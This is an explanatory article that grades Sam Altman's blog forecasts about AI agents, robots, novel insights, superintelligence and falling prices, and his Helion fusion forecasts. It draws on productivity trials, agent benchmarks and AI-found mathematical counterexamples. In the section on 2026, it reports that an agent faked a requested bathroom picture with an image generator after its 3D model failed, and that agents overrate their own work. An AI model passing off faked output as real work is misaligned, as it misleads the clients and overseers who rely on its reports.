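# Timeline predictions in Sam Altman's blog posts and how they have fared

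## What Altman's posts forecast, and how a forecast is scored

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Between September 2024 and June 2025, he published four posts on his personal site that gave rough dates or rates for the progress of artificial intelligence. *The Intelligence Age* appeared on 23 September 2024. *Reflections*, a look back at nearly nine years of OpenAI, followed on 5 January 2025 (California time), and *Three Observations*, on the economics of AI, on 9 February 2025. *The Gentle Singularity* appeared on 10 June 2025.

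The posts contain five forecasts that evidence could, at least in principle, prove right or wrong. They are superintelligence within "a few thousand days", agents at work in companies in 2025, systems that produce new insights in 2026, robots in 2027, and a tenfold fall each year in the cost of using AI.

Altman calls artificial general intelligence (AGI) a weakly defined term. In *Three Observations* he used it to mean a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. Superintelligence means AI much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, though Altman's posts give no test for it. OpenAI had earlier described it as "vastly smarter than humans", as VentureBeat noted in its coverage of the September post.

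An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. In February 2025 Altman described the kind he thought most important, an agent that could do most of what a software engineer with a few years' experience at a top company can do, on tasks lasting up to a couple of days. It would need a lot of human supervision and would be oddly bad at some things. He expected this "eventually" and gave no year.

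### The wording of the five forecasts

Judging a forecast requires a resolution criterion, which is an observable fact, fixed in advance, that decides whether the forecast came true. Altman didn't set any, so the fairest substitute is to judge each forecast by both a loose and a strict reading, the weakest and strongest claims a reasonable person could take from his words. The readings in the table are interpretations of the quoted passages, not Altman's own statements.

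| Forecast | Post | Hedge | Deadline | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superintelligence in a few thousand days" | *The Intelligence Age* | "possible"; "it may take longer" | No fixed date | AI outdoes the best experts in several intellectual fields | AI is much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work |
| Agents "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" | *Reflections* | "may" | End of 2025 | Agents do real work at some companies, and a few of those measurably produce more | Agents raise output across many industries, by enough to show in productivity figures |
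| "systems that can figure out novel insights" | *The Gentle Singularity* | "will likely" | End of 2026 | An AI system finds at least one result that experts accept as new and worth having | AI systems regularly originate important ideas in several sciences, with little human steering |
| "robots that can do tasks in the real world" | *The Gentle Singularity* | "may" | End of 2027 | General-purpose robots do some useful work outside laboratories | Robots handle many kinds of task in unfamiliar homes and workplaces, with no remote operator |
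| The cost of a given level of AI "falls about 10x every 12 months" | *Three Observations* | None, apart from "about" | None; a yearly rate | The lowest price of reaching a set score falls about tenfold a year on some standard tests | The price falls about tenfold in every year, on nearly all such tests |

The superintelligence sentence is the vaguest of the five. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*, quotes Altman as writing, "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days". Altman immediately added that it might take longer but that he was confident of getting there, so his confidence applies to the event and not the date. *Reflections* has the same pattern. Altman was "now confident" that OpenAI knew how to build AGI but gave no year for it, and he hedged the next sentence, about agents in 2025, with "we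 believe" and "may".

The second part of Altman's January 2025 forecast about agents, which concerns company output, is much harder to satisfy than the first, because a company can give an agent a job without producing noticeably more. In June, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that 2025 had already seen the arrival of agents that can do "real cognitive work". That is an easier standard than January's, and anyone who grades the January forecast by it ignores the part about company output. But Altman also wrote in February that people would mostly spend their time in 2025 as they had in 2024. He evidently didn't expect working life to be unrecognisable by December, which is some reason not to read the January forecast too strictly.

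Taken literally, Altman's forecast about robots was already true when he wrote it. Factory arms weld cars and small robots vacuum floors, and both are tasks in the real world. He must have meant something more general, since a few paragraphs later he imagined humanoid robots that mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories. Even the loose reading therefore requires general-purpose machines.

Unlike the other four claims, the price claim was offered as an observation about what was already happening. Altman's one example was that the price per token fell about 150-fold between two OpenAI models, GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. (A token is the unit of text by which companies price AI use, about three quarters of an English word.) He made his conclusions conditional, writing "If these three observations continue to hold true", and named no year by which the price would reach any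 level. One can still check whether the rate was right when he described it and whether it has held since. But if prices had stopped falling the following month, his statement would not have been a failed prediction in the way that a missed deadline is.

### What a hedge does to the score

It may seem pedantic to fuss over "may" and "likely". The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, makes the difference visible. For a single forecast it is

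(p − outcome)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For a set of forecasts one takes the mean of these squares, the form laid out in the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, a forecaster who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and anyone can get 0.25 by answering 0.5 to everything.

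Altman gave words rather than probabilities, so scoring his forecasts requires assigning numbers to those words. As an illustration, "likely" can be set at 0.75 and "may" at 0.4, though another reader could defend quite different values. If the event happens, "likely" scores (0.75 − 1)², or 0.06, and "may" scores (0.4 − 1)², or 0.36. If it does not happen, "likely" scores 0.56 and "may" scores 0.16.

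So a forecaster who sticks to "may" always scores between 0.16 and 0.36, which is neither good nor terrible, whatever happens. People seldom keep score this way, though. They remember a "may" that came true as foresight and barely hold a failed one against the forecaster, because the word allowed for failure.

"Possible" is weaker still. A person can call something possible whether they think its probability is 5 percent or 60 percent. The superintelligence sentence also gives no firm date, so scoring it would require inventing both a probability and a date. Of the four forward-looking forecasts, only the one for 2026, which says "will likely", commits Altman to better than even odds.

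The score also depends on how the grader interprets the forecast. The formula needs an outcome of 1 or 0, and when the event is vaguely worded, the grader can choose which to use. Suppose a forecast calls an event "likely", and the event happens on a loose reading but not on a strict one. The forecast scores 0.06 on the loose reading and 0.56 on the strict one, so a critic and an admirer could agree on every fact and still report opposite grades.

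### Two forecasts with a year and no "may"

Altman has written more plainly about nuclear fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei that powers the sun. Helion, a company in Washington State, is trying to generate electricity from it. Altman says he first invested in Helion in 2014. He became chairman in 2015, according to *Sam Altman's fusion startup Helion Energy hits 150 million degree plasma temperature* (Blum, 2026). In November 2021 he led a $500 million funding round, which Helion's chief executive announced in *Announcing Helion's latest fundraise of $500 million* (Kirtley, 2021). Altman's share was $375 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Fusion power startup Helion raises $425M in funding* (2025).

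On the day of that announcement, Altman wrote on his blog that Helion had "a clear path to net electricity by 2024". In July 2022 he wrote that the company was progressing faster than he had expected and was "on pace in 2024" to demonstrate "Q > 1 fusion" and resolve every question blocking the design of a mass-producible generator.

Q is a ratio of energy out to energy in. In *How to make fusion electricity without ignition*, Kirtley (2025) distinguishes two relevant versions. Scientific gain is the power that the fusion reactions release divided by the power that heats the plasma, the hot, electrically charged gas in which fusion takes place. Engineering gain is the electricity a plant delivers divided by the electricity it uses to run itself. When fusion researchers write Q > 1 without specifying which version, they usually mean scientific gain.

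Net electricity is a separate milestone, reached when the machine makes more electricity than it uses. Neither milestone guarantees the other. A machine with wasteful heating can pass Q = 1 in the plasma and still use more electricity than it makes. Helion's design aims to produce net electricity with Q below 1. It has no steam turbine. Instead, the expanding plasma pushes back on the magnetic field around it and drives current straight into the coils. Kirtley argues that this recovery makes net electricity possible at such a low Q. If a pulse takes 100 units of energy and the machine recovers 95 of them, fusion has to supply only the missing 5, ignoring other losses. Altman therefore made two distinct forecasts about 2024, and Helion could have met only one of them.

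It met neither. Polaris, the prototype that Helion built for the purpose, began operating only at the end of 2024, according to a press release of 13 February 2026 (Helion, 2026). Helion also reported that in January Polaris had become the first privately developed machine to achieve measurable fusion with deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and that it had reached a plasma temperature of 150 million degrees Celsius. Both results are real progress, but neither is an energy gain.

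As of spring 2026, no published results confirmed net power from Polaris, according to Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline*. In August, Shankland (2026) wrote in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* that only the National Ignition Facility, a US government laser laboratory, had ever reached Q > 1. Shankland works for Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a competitor of Helion, but Helion has announced no such result.

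Helion has meanwhile changed its goal for Polaris. On its page about the machine, *Converting fusion energy into electricity*, the aim is now to "demonstrate electricity from fusion", which means showing that some fusion energy ended up as electricity, however much the machine consumed. The company explains there that "net electricity" was a less clear term than it had intended. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) points out that the term is in common use and has a definite meaning. It also reports that Helion's first commercial plant, Orion, has been delayed and will not reach full power before 2029 or 2030.

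Some physicists doubt that Helion's approach can work. Timothée Nicolas told Neuhauser that the company's assumptions looked "wrong by orders of magnitude". Helion replies that it recovers energy far more efficiently than older estimates allow, and does so before its fuel cools. The company publishes little of its data, so outsiders have trouble judging who is right. A forecast about 2024 can be scored without settling this dispute.

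Both forecasts therefore get an outcome of 0. If "clear path" and "on pace" each mean a probability of 0.75, the same as "likely", each forecast scores 0.56, more than twice as bad as the 0.25 from guessing by coin flip. At a probability of 0.9, each would score 0.81. If Altman had written that Helion "may" reach net electricity by 2024, the same miss would have scored 0.16.

On the day of Altman's first post, Kirtley wrote in the funding announcement that Helion expected Polaris to demonstrate net electricity in 2024, and readers of the two texts would naturally have taken them to mean the same. It is therefore a stretch to defend Altman's forecasts by saying that having a path to a goal doesn't mean reaching it, or that "on pace" only described the state of things in July 2022. The second half of the July 2022 forecast fared no better. Blum reported that in February 2026 Helion was not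 yet assembling Orion's reactor because the design still needed work. Readers should be cautious about how much they infer from these misses, since all of them trace back to one late machine and are closer to a single bad forecast than to a track record.

### The objection from commercial interest

A reader might reasonably question whether the AI posts should be graded as forecasts. OpenAI was raising money when *The Intelligence Age* appeared, and investors will pay more for a company that may be a few years from superintelligence than for one that sells a chatbot. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (April 2026) says that many of Altman's statements seem more like "hustles" or "pitches" than attempts to think about the future, and uses *The Gentle Singularity* as the example.

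The posts give this some support. In *Three Observations*, Altman concluded from his claims about AI's economics that he saw "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future". Of his two Helion posts, one accompanied a funding round and the other ended with a list of job openings.

But an interest in the outcome is a reason to check a forecast, not evidence that it is false. People who sell things are sometimes right about them, and the head of a leading laboratory sees results months before the public does, which ought to make his guesses about the next year or two better than an outsider's. Helion is an awkward case for this last point, because Altman was its chairman and presumably knew the company very well. In 2022, however, Polaris had yet to run, so there were no results from it for an insider to see, whereas by early 2025 OpenAI had working models and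 could measure how fast they were improving. Inside knowledge should therefore help more with his AI forecasts than with his Helion forecast, and more with those for 2025 and 2026 than with those about robots or superintelligence.

Altman has not always raised expectations. Two weeks after *Reflections*, when rumours spread online that OpenAI had already achieved AGI in private, he publicly told people to expect less, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*. This is only weak evidence of candour, because a seller also has reason to play down a rumour that its next product can't live up to.

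If fundraising shaped Altman's dates, as the sales-pitch theory holds, his errors should mostly run in one direction, with events arriving later than he wrote and effects turning out smaller. An honest forecaster with poor information would miss in both directions. The Helion errors run in the direction the theory predicts.

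## Agents at work in 2025 and robots in 2027

Altman's forecast about agents in 2025 is his only AI forecast whose deadline has passed. He wrote that agents may "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies". The evidence for the first claim is much stronger than for the second.

Altman began to soften the forecast five weeks after making it, when he wrote that OpenAI was starting to roll out agents that would "eventually feel like virtual co-workers", without saying in what year. By June he was treating the forecast as met. He wrote that agents doing "real cognitive work" had arrived, and the only work he named was programming.

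### Which agents went to work

Early in 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that clicks and types in a web browser on the user's behalf. The more general ChatGPT Agent followed in July. Programmers got better tools when Anthropic, the rival laboratory that makes the Claude models, released Claude Code in February and OpenAI released its Codex agent in May. Both take an instruction such as "fix this bug", read the project's files, change the code, run the tests and try again if they fail.

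A few companies had agents at work before any of these came out. Axios' *AI agents coming soon to a workplace near you* reported, just after Altman's post, that some firms were already running small pilots in drug discovery, project management and marketing. If a pilot were enough to count as joining the workforce, Altman would have been forecasting something that had already happened. A sensible minimum is that people give agents part of their ordinary work and rely on the result.

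The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that the forecast failed. He judges OpenAI by the promises of Kevin Weil, then its chief product officer, who said soon after Altman's post that ChatGPT would start "doing things in the real world for you". Weil gave modest examples, such as filling out online forms and booking restaurant tables, and later said there was "no question" that OpenAI would manage it, according to Newport's longer article in The New Yorker, *Why A.I. Didn’t Transform Our Lives in 2025* (2025). Newport describes ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. He also cites Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who complained of "overpredictions" and thought "Decade of the Agent" a better name than year of the agent.

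Newport is persuasive about office work in general. But he grants that Claude Code and Codex had become "impressively adept" at programming, which he mistakenly credits to "previous years". Both agents date from 2025, so his own evidence supports the view that agents began doing real work in programming that year and disappointed almost everywhere else.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best measurement of "everywhere else". The paper uses 240 freelance projects, mostly from people who sell their work on Upwork, including product designs, animations, architectural plans and data analysis. Each project came with the client's brief, the input files and the version a professional had delivered. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Agents received the same brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client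 would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5 percent of the projects.

That is close to nothing, though the index leaves out much of what agents were good at. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end development, the part of programming that users never see. They also chose projects partly because earlier tests had focused so heavily on software and writing. So the index gives a good idea of how narrow agents were in 2025, but little evidence of how useful they were to a software company.

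### Whether companies produced more

Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomized trial on programmers between February and June 2025. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on mature software projects they had known for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude models of the time. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent.

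The result surprised many people, and it counts against the view that AI had already changed output by the spring of 2025. But it covers only the first half of the year, and only skilled people working on code they knew very well, who probably had the least to gain from AI.

METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results the following February (METR 2026). It had 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. The ten returning developers now finished tasks about 18 percent faster with AI, and the 47 new ones about 4 percent faster. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9 percent slowdown.

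METR thinks these numbers understate the benefit, because developers had grown unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of those METR surveyed said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it, which is the kind of task that would have shown a large effect. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task took. METR concludes that AI had probably begun to speed these developers up, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

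The strongest case that coding agents changed some companies' output in 2025 starts with experienced programmers turning down paid work on their own projects because they would have to do half of it without AI. METR also mentions that Claude Code, then about a year old, wrote roughly 4 percent of commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code. A software company's output consists largely of code, so it would be odd if no company had produced noticeably more.

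But developers are poor judges of their own speed, as METR's first trial showed. Time saved on a task also isn't the same as extra output. In a separate analysis of records from coding agents, METR (2026) warned that people use agents on the tasks where agents help most, and that they use some of the saved time to build nice-to-have tools they would otherwise have skipped. Finishing such a task ten times faster may be worth very little to the company.

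Surveys of whole firms find a small effect. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, summarizes a revised working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research in which 78 percent of firms in an international survey of executives used AI. The executives thought AI had added about 0.2 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over the previous three years, with almost no net effect on employment. That estimate covers every kind of AI, including chatbots, so the part due to agents in 2025 must be smaller. Official productivity figures move by more than 0.2 points for other reasons, so nobody could detect such an effect in them. Orrell also cites Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who found that revenue per worker had risen at the seven largest technology companies and stayed flat at the other 493 firms in the S&P 500. The seven use coding agents heavily,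 but several of them also sell AI, and rising sales would lift revenue per worker even if their engineers had become no more productive.

The forecast was partly right. Agents did join the workforce in 2025, but almost entirely in programming. The claim about company output was wrong on the strict reading, because productivity figures showed no gain. It probably came true on the loose reading at some software firms, though no measurement from 2025 establishes that. Because Altman wrote only "may", his Brier score is better if the forecast counts as a miss.

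### What arrived in 2026

Agents improved a great deal in the year after the deadline. The forecast still counts as a miss, but the later progress shows how far off its timing was.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose fastest. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published by the Center for AI Safety less than a year after the index, reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 15.8 percent of projects. Some of the rise came from a better set-up, which gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticize its work before delivery. In November, according to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, against 20.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Newport had quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus as saying that the language models inside these agents would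 never be capable of what their makers promised. That prediction is hard to reconcile with a rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in thirteen months with the same general kind of model.

A high score on the index would not mean that an agent can do a freelancer's job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that such tests consist of well-defined, fairly self-contained tasks, while jobs mostly don't. The Center for AI Safety showed three of Fable 5's deliverables in detail and judged that none would pass as finished work. Its engagement ring, for instance, was far better than earlier agents' attempts but had crude rounded prongs. Agents also tend to overrate their own output, so the Center gave each one a critic. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, which means it still failed on more than half of the projects.

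In February 2025, Altman described a software agent that would handle tasks of up to a couple of days but need a lot of supervision, so failings like these are consistent with his description. In programming, that agent has more or less arrived. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of whether a code change is good enough for a real project to accept. He also relays an account from Joe Haddad, an engineer at the software company Vercel, who said his team used Fable 5.2 to finish projects in a few days after spending weeks on them with other models. Anthropic chose that testimonial for its launch, so it presumably shows the model at its best. Altman gave no year for this agent, so the prediction can't be scored on timing, but it has held up better than the forecast he dated.

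Outside programming, the time a task takes people is a poor measure of what agents can do. The Center for AI Safety found no tendency for agents to fail more often on projects that had taken people longer. Agents can produce digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe a piece of music. They also need supervision. When one brief called for a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 built a malformed 3D model and used an image generator to fake the picture. On longer professional workflows, the best agent passes 45.9 percent of the 122 tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, so a manager who delegates such work can expect to redo or repair about half of it.

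The best evidence that a company's output has changed comes from Anthropic itself, which reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that writing code is only part of a researcher's job, so eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. From the eightfold figure, he estimated that coding agents had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

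METR has since looked at results instead of lines of code. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current speed-up but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Even at one of the companies best placed to benefit from agents, then, most of the effect seems to have come in 2026.

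Outside the laboratories, the change is still hard to find. Newport cites a remark, passed on by the educator Sal Khan, that agents were "capable" of replacing 80 percent of the staff at one call centre, but this is not evidence that they have done so. Slok finds that productivity growth across the economy has not sped up in the AI era, according to Orrell. The executives in the international survey expect AI to add 0.6 percentage points a year over the next three years, three times what they credit it with so far, so they too think most of the effect is still to come. Eleven months after its deadline, Altman's forecast, read strictly, has still not come true.

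The delay probably has as much to do with companies as with agents. Lareina Yee, a senior partner at the consultancy McKinsey, told Axios in January 2025 that the biggest obstacle would be people, not technology, because firms would have to reorganize around the agents. That fits a year in which agents improved enormously but national statistics barely changed. Others also underestimated the delay, including some with no product to sell. The economist Anton Korinek told Axios that any job done entirely at a computer would be "amenable to AI agents" within 24 months. That deadline falls next month, and unless "amenable" is read very loosely, Korinek's prediction will miss by more than Altman's did.

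### Robots by the end of 2027

Altman's robot forecast is for 2027, which has not begun, so it can't be judged yet. The blogger thezvi pointed out at the time, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, that how bold the forecast is depends on the word "may" and on what counts as a task in the real world, a description that already fits the work of factory arms and robot vacuums.

Robots come last in Altman's sequence, after agents and new insights. In an April 2022 post about DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, he wrote that people once expected AI to take over physical work first, then mental work and finally creative work. He thought it would happen in the opposite order. His prediction has held up rather well, which is one reason to think his late date for robots was a considered guess.

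A fair strict reading of the robot prediction is that general-purpose robots do varied, paid work in places that nobody built or rearranged for them. The work should be paid because companies can stage a demonstration of almost anything. It should vary because factory robots can already do a single repetitive task, such as moving boxes. The robots must also run themselves, since a person who steers a robot remotely is still doing the work.

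Driverless taxis show why every part of this is necessary. They carry paying passengers through ordinary streets with nobody at the wheel, but they do only one job. Newport notes that Waymo, which runs such taxis, has to map each city by hand before it can operate there, which is slow and expensive. A household robot that needed the same preparation for every kitchen would never pay for itself.

AI models are getting better at controlling robots. Hinchcliffe reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo Sim, a test in which a model operates two simulated robot arms, while GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8 percent. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports "substantial progress on robotics evaluations" for the model. Fable is a general model that also writes software and analyses documents. Factory arms lack this generality, and if a model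 can supply it, engineers won't have to program a robot separately for every chore.

A simulation leaves out much of what makes physical work hard, such as slippery plates, tangled cloth, worn joints and a child running through the room. Small error rates also add up. Suppose a chore takes 20 steps, the robot gets each step right with probability *p*, and it can't recover from a mistake. The chance of finishing the chore is then

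p²⁰

which comes to 36 percent when *p* is 0.95, 82 percent when it is 0.99 and 98 percent when it is 0.999. A robot that looks impressive in a short video may still fail at most of the chores in a house. Real robots can sometimes notice a mistake and try again, which helps a lot, but not with a broken plate.

Agents are a rough guide to what will happen with robots. They became useful first in programming, where a computer can test the result and a failed attempt does little harm. A year later, most companies had little to show for them. Robots will probably start in warehouses and factories for similar reasons, but unlike software, they also have to be built, delivered and repaired. Altman therefore has a good chance of being right on the loose reading, that general-purpose robots will do some useful work outside laboratories by the end of 2027. The strict reading looks unlikely to be met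 in thirteen months.

To change that verdict, a single model of robot would need to meet roughly these conditions by 31 December 2027. Ordinary customers must be able to buy or hire it, and it must do at least five quite different jobs, such as loading a dishwasher, folding laundry, stocking shelves, cleaning a bathroom and unpacking deliveries. It must work in at least a hundred homes or workplaces that its makers never saw in advance, finish nine in ten jobs without help, and be controlled by remote operators for less than 5% of its working time. Someone other than the manufacturer must have checked the figures. The exact thresholds are debatable, but they should not change once 2027 begins.

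## New discoveries in 2026 and tenfold yearly price falls

Altman's forecasts about insights and costs are easier to check than those about agents and robots, because mathematicians publish their proofs and AI companies publish their prices. In June 2025 he wrote that systems able to "figure out novel insights" would likely arrive in 2026. With less than a month of the year left, the forecast has already come true on the loose reading. Whether it has come true on the strict reading depends on whether novel insights in mathematics alone are enough.

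### What AI had found before the forecast

One accepted new result would satisfy the loose reading, and one arguably existed four weeks before Altman's post. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which pairs a language model with an automatic scorer. The model proposes changes to a computer program, the scorer runs each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method from 1969. Computers can break a large grid multiplication into many small ones, so the proportion saved grows with the size of the grids.

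Altman's wording does not rule out search, and on the loose reading his prediction carried very little risk. One could object that AlphaEvolve does more searching than thinking, because people had to write the scorer and therefore knew in advance exactly what a good answer would look like.

Read strictly, the prediction requires AI systems to regularly produce important ideas in several sciences with little human guidance. A result can reasonably count as important if specialists had looked for it and failed to find it.

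### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat sheet can lie exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. One can do better with the same grid by choosing a longer unit. If the unit is five grid steps, each point has four partners straight along the rows and columns and eight more at a slant (three steps one way and four the other), which makes about 6*n* pairs. Erdős pushed this trick as far as it goes and reached

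n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where *C* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the count rises only slightly faster than *n* itself. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better.

He was wrong. In May OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for infinitely many values of *n*, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. At a million points, n^0.014 is only about 1.2, an improvement too small to notice in a drawing. But this factor keeps growing with *n*, so eventually the new arrangements have more pairs than any grid with the same number of points.

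Nine outside mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, checked the proof and published a shorter version with comments in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. The construction starts with a regular lattice of points in a space of many dimensions and projects it onto the plane. Some pairs of lattice points differ by exactly one unit in every (complex) coordinate, so their projections are also exactly one unit apart. The hard part is finding lattices with enough of these pairs. The model took them from algebraic number theory, which studies extensions of the whole numbers, and let the number of dimensions grow without limit. Number theorists already knew how to build such lattices and had used them to design codes, but using ever more dimensions to answer a question about the plane was new.

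Noga Alon thinks everyone in the field had worked on the problem at some point, but Thomas Bloom points out that most of them were probably trying to prove the conjecture, because Erdős believed it. Refuting it required someone who doubted Erdős, expected number theory to help, and knew a rather remote part of number theory well. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, admits he never thought of trying to disprove it. He was relieved that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof, because he thought a proof would have required a major new idea. He would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation".

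The result also meets the criterion that the model work without much human steering. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics and was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems. According to Alon and colleagues, the model produced the mathematical argument in one go. People then improved the exposition and simplified several steps.

### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about polynomial maps, which move each point of a space to a new place by a rule that uses only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume around each point. If the determinant is never zero, two points that are close enough together can't land on the same spot. The conjecture said that then no two points land on the same spot, however far apart they are, and that another polynomial map can therefore undo the first.

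In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reported. The map's determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points,

(0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2),

to the single point (−1/4, 0, 0). A patient student can confirm this with a pencil. Within a day or so of the announcement, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, had also confirmed it with the proof-checking program Isabelle.

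Terence Tao explains in his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) why the map is far easier to check than to find. For a map of this size, more than a thousand coefficients in the determinant have to cancel, many more than there are coefficients to adjust, so a random computer search would almost certainly fail. Tao also describes how the example works. A typical cubic polynomial is a product of three linear factors, so there are three ways to split it into a linear factor and a quadratic. The map is equivalent to multiplying the two parts together, so three different starting points give the same cubic. After a small change to the cubic, it is still clear which factor was the linear one, so nearby points never give the same cubic. Surprisingly, the space of suitable pairs is ordinary three-dimensional space under a change of coordinates, and Tao has no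 fully satisfying explanation for that.

The division of labour is less clear here than in the unit distance case. According to Ramos and colleagues, the announcement credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question, and Fable with work leading to the map. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

Two results of this rank in two months are a small sample for judging whether such discoveries happen "regularly", but AI use is also growing in ordinary mathematical research. *Data Insights*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports that 25 percent of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4 percent in April. Six percent credited AI with a substantial contribution.

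### Outside mathematics

Experimental science has nothing comparable. A proof is complete once someone has checked it, but a promising idea in biology still needs months of laboratory work to become a discovery. AI can greatly speed up the search for ideas without doing much to speed up the laboratory work. Epoch AI found acknowledgements of language models in 17 percent of biology preprints, but helping with a paper is very different from originating its main idea.

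The novel-insight forecast therefore came true on the loose reading. On the strict reading, it came true in mathematics but fails if "several sciences" must include an experimental one. With "likely" set at 0.75, as before, the Brier score is 0.06 if the forecast counts as true and 0.56 if it doesn't. The lower score seems fairer, because Altman predicted insights without specifying the subjects.

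Altman may even have been too cautious when he wrote in February 2025 that the software agents he expected would not have "the biggest new ideas". Gowers was similarly cautious in his first assessment of the unit distance proof. He suspected that an expert would have needed only a few hints to reconstruct it, because most of the ingredients were already in the literature. But he also bet that AI would soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than they had looked. The Jacobian counterexample followed two months later.

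### Altman's price example

To test Altman's tenfold rule, one has to measure the price at fixed capability, meaning the lowest price at which, on a given date, one can use a model that reaches a set score on some test. If that price falls from P₁ to P₂ in *m* months, the yearly rate is

(P₁/P₂)^(12/m)

Altman compared the tenfold yearly fall in AI prices with Moore's law, which he gave as a doubling every 18 months, or about 1.6-fold a year. Over three years, that pace makes computing four times cheaper, while a tenfold yearly fall makes AI a thousand times cheaper.

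GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the two models in Altman's example, came out 14 months apart, so a 150-fold price drop would be about 73-fold a year. Under his rule of tenfold yearly falls, prices would drop only 15-fold over those 14 months. The example would illustrate the rule poorly even if the 150-fold figure were right, and the models' launch prices don't support that figure.

| Model | Launch | Input price per million tokens | Blended price per million tokens | Blended fall from GPT-4 | Fall per year |
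|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $30 | $37.50 | | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $5 | $7.50 | 5-fold | about 4-fold |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | $0.15 | $0.26 | about 140-fold | about 40-fold |

The input prices come from *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), and the blended prices come from Epoch AI. The blended prices are consistent with a mix of three input tokens to one output token. Output tokens are the text the model writes, and they cost more. Altman's figure is close to GPT-4o mini's, a smaller and cheaper model released two months after GPT-4o. He most likely confused the two. GPT-4o's price had fallen more slowly than his rule requires.

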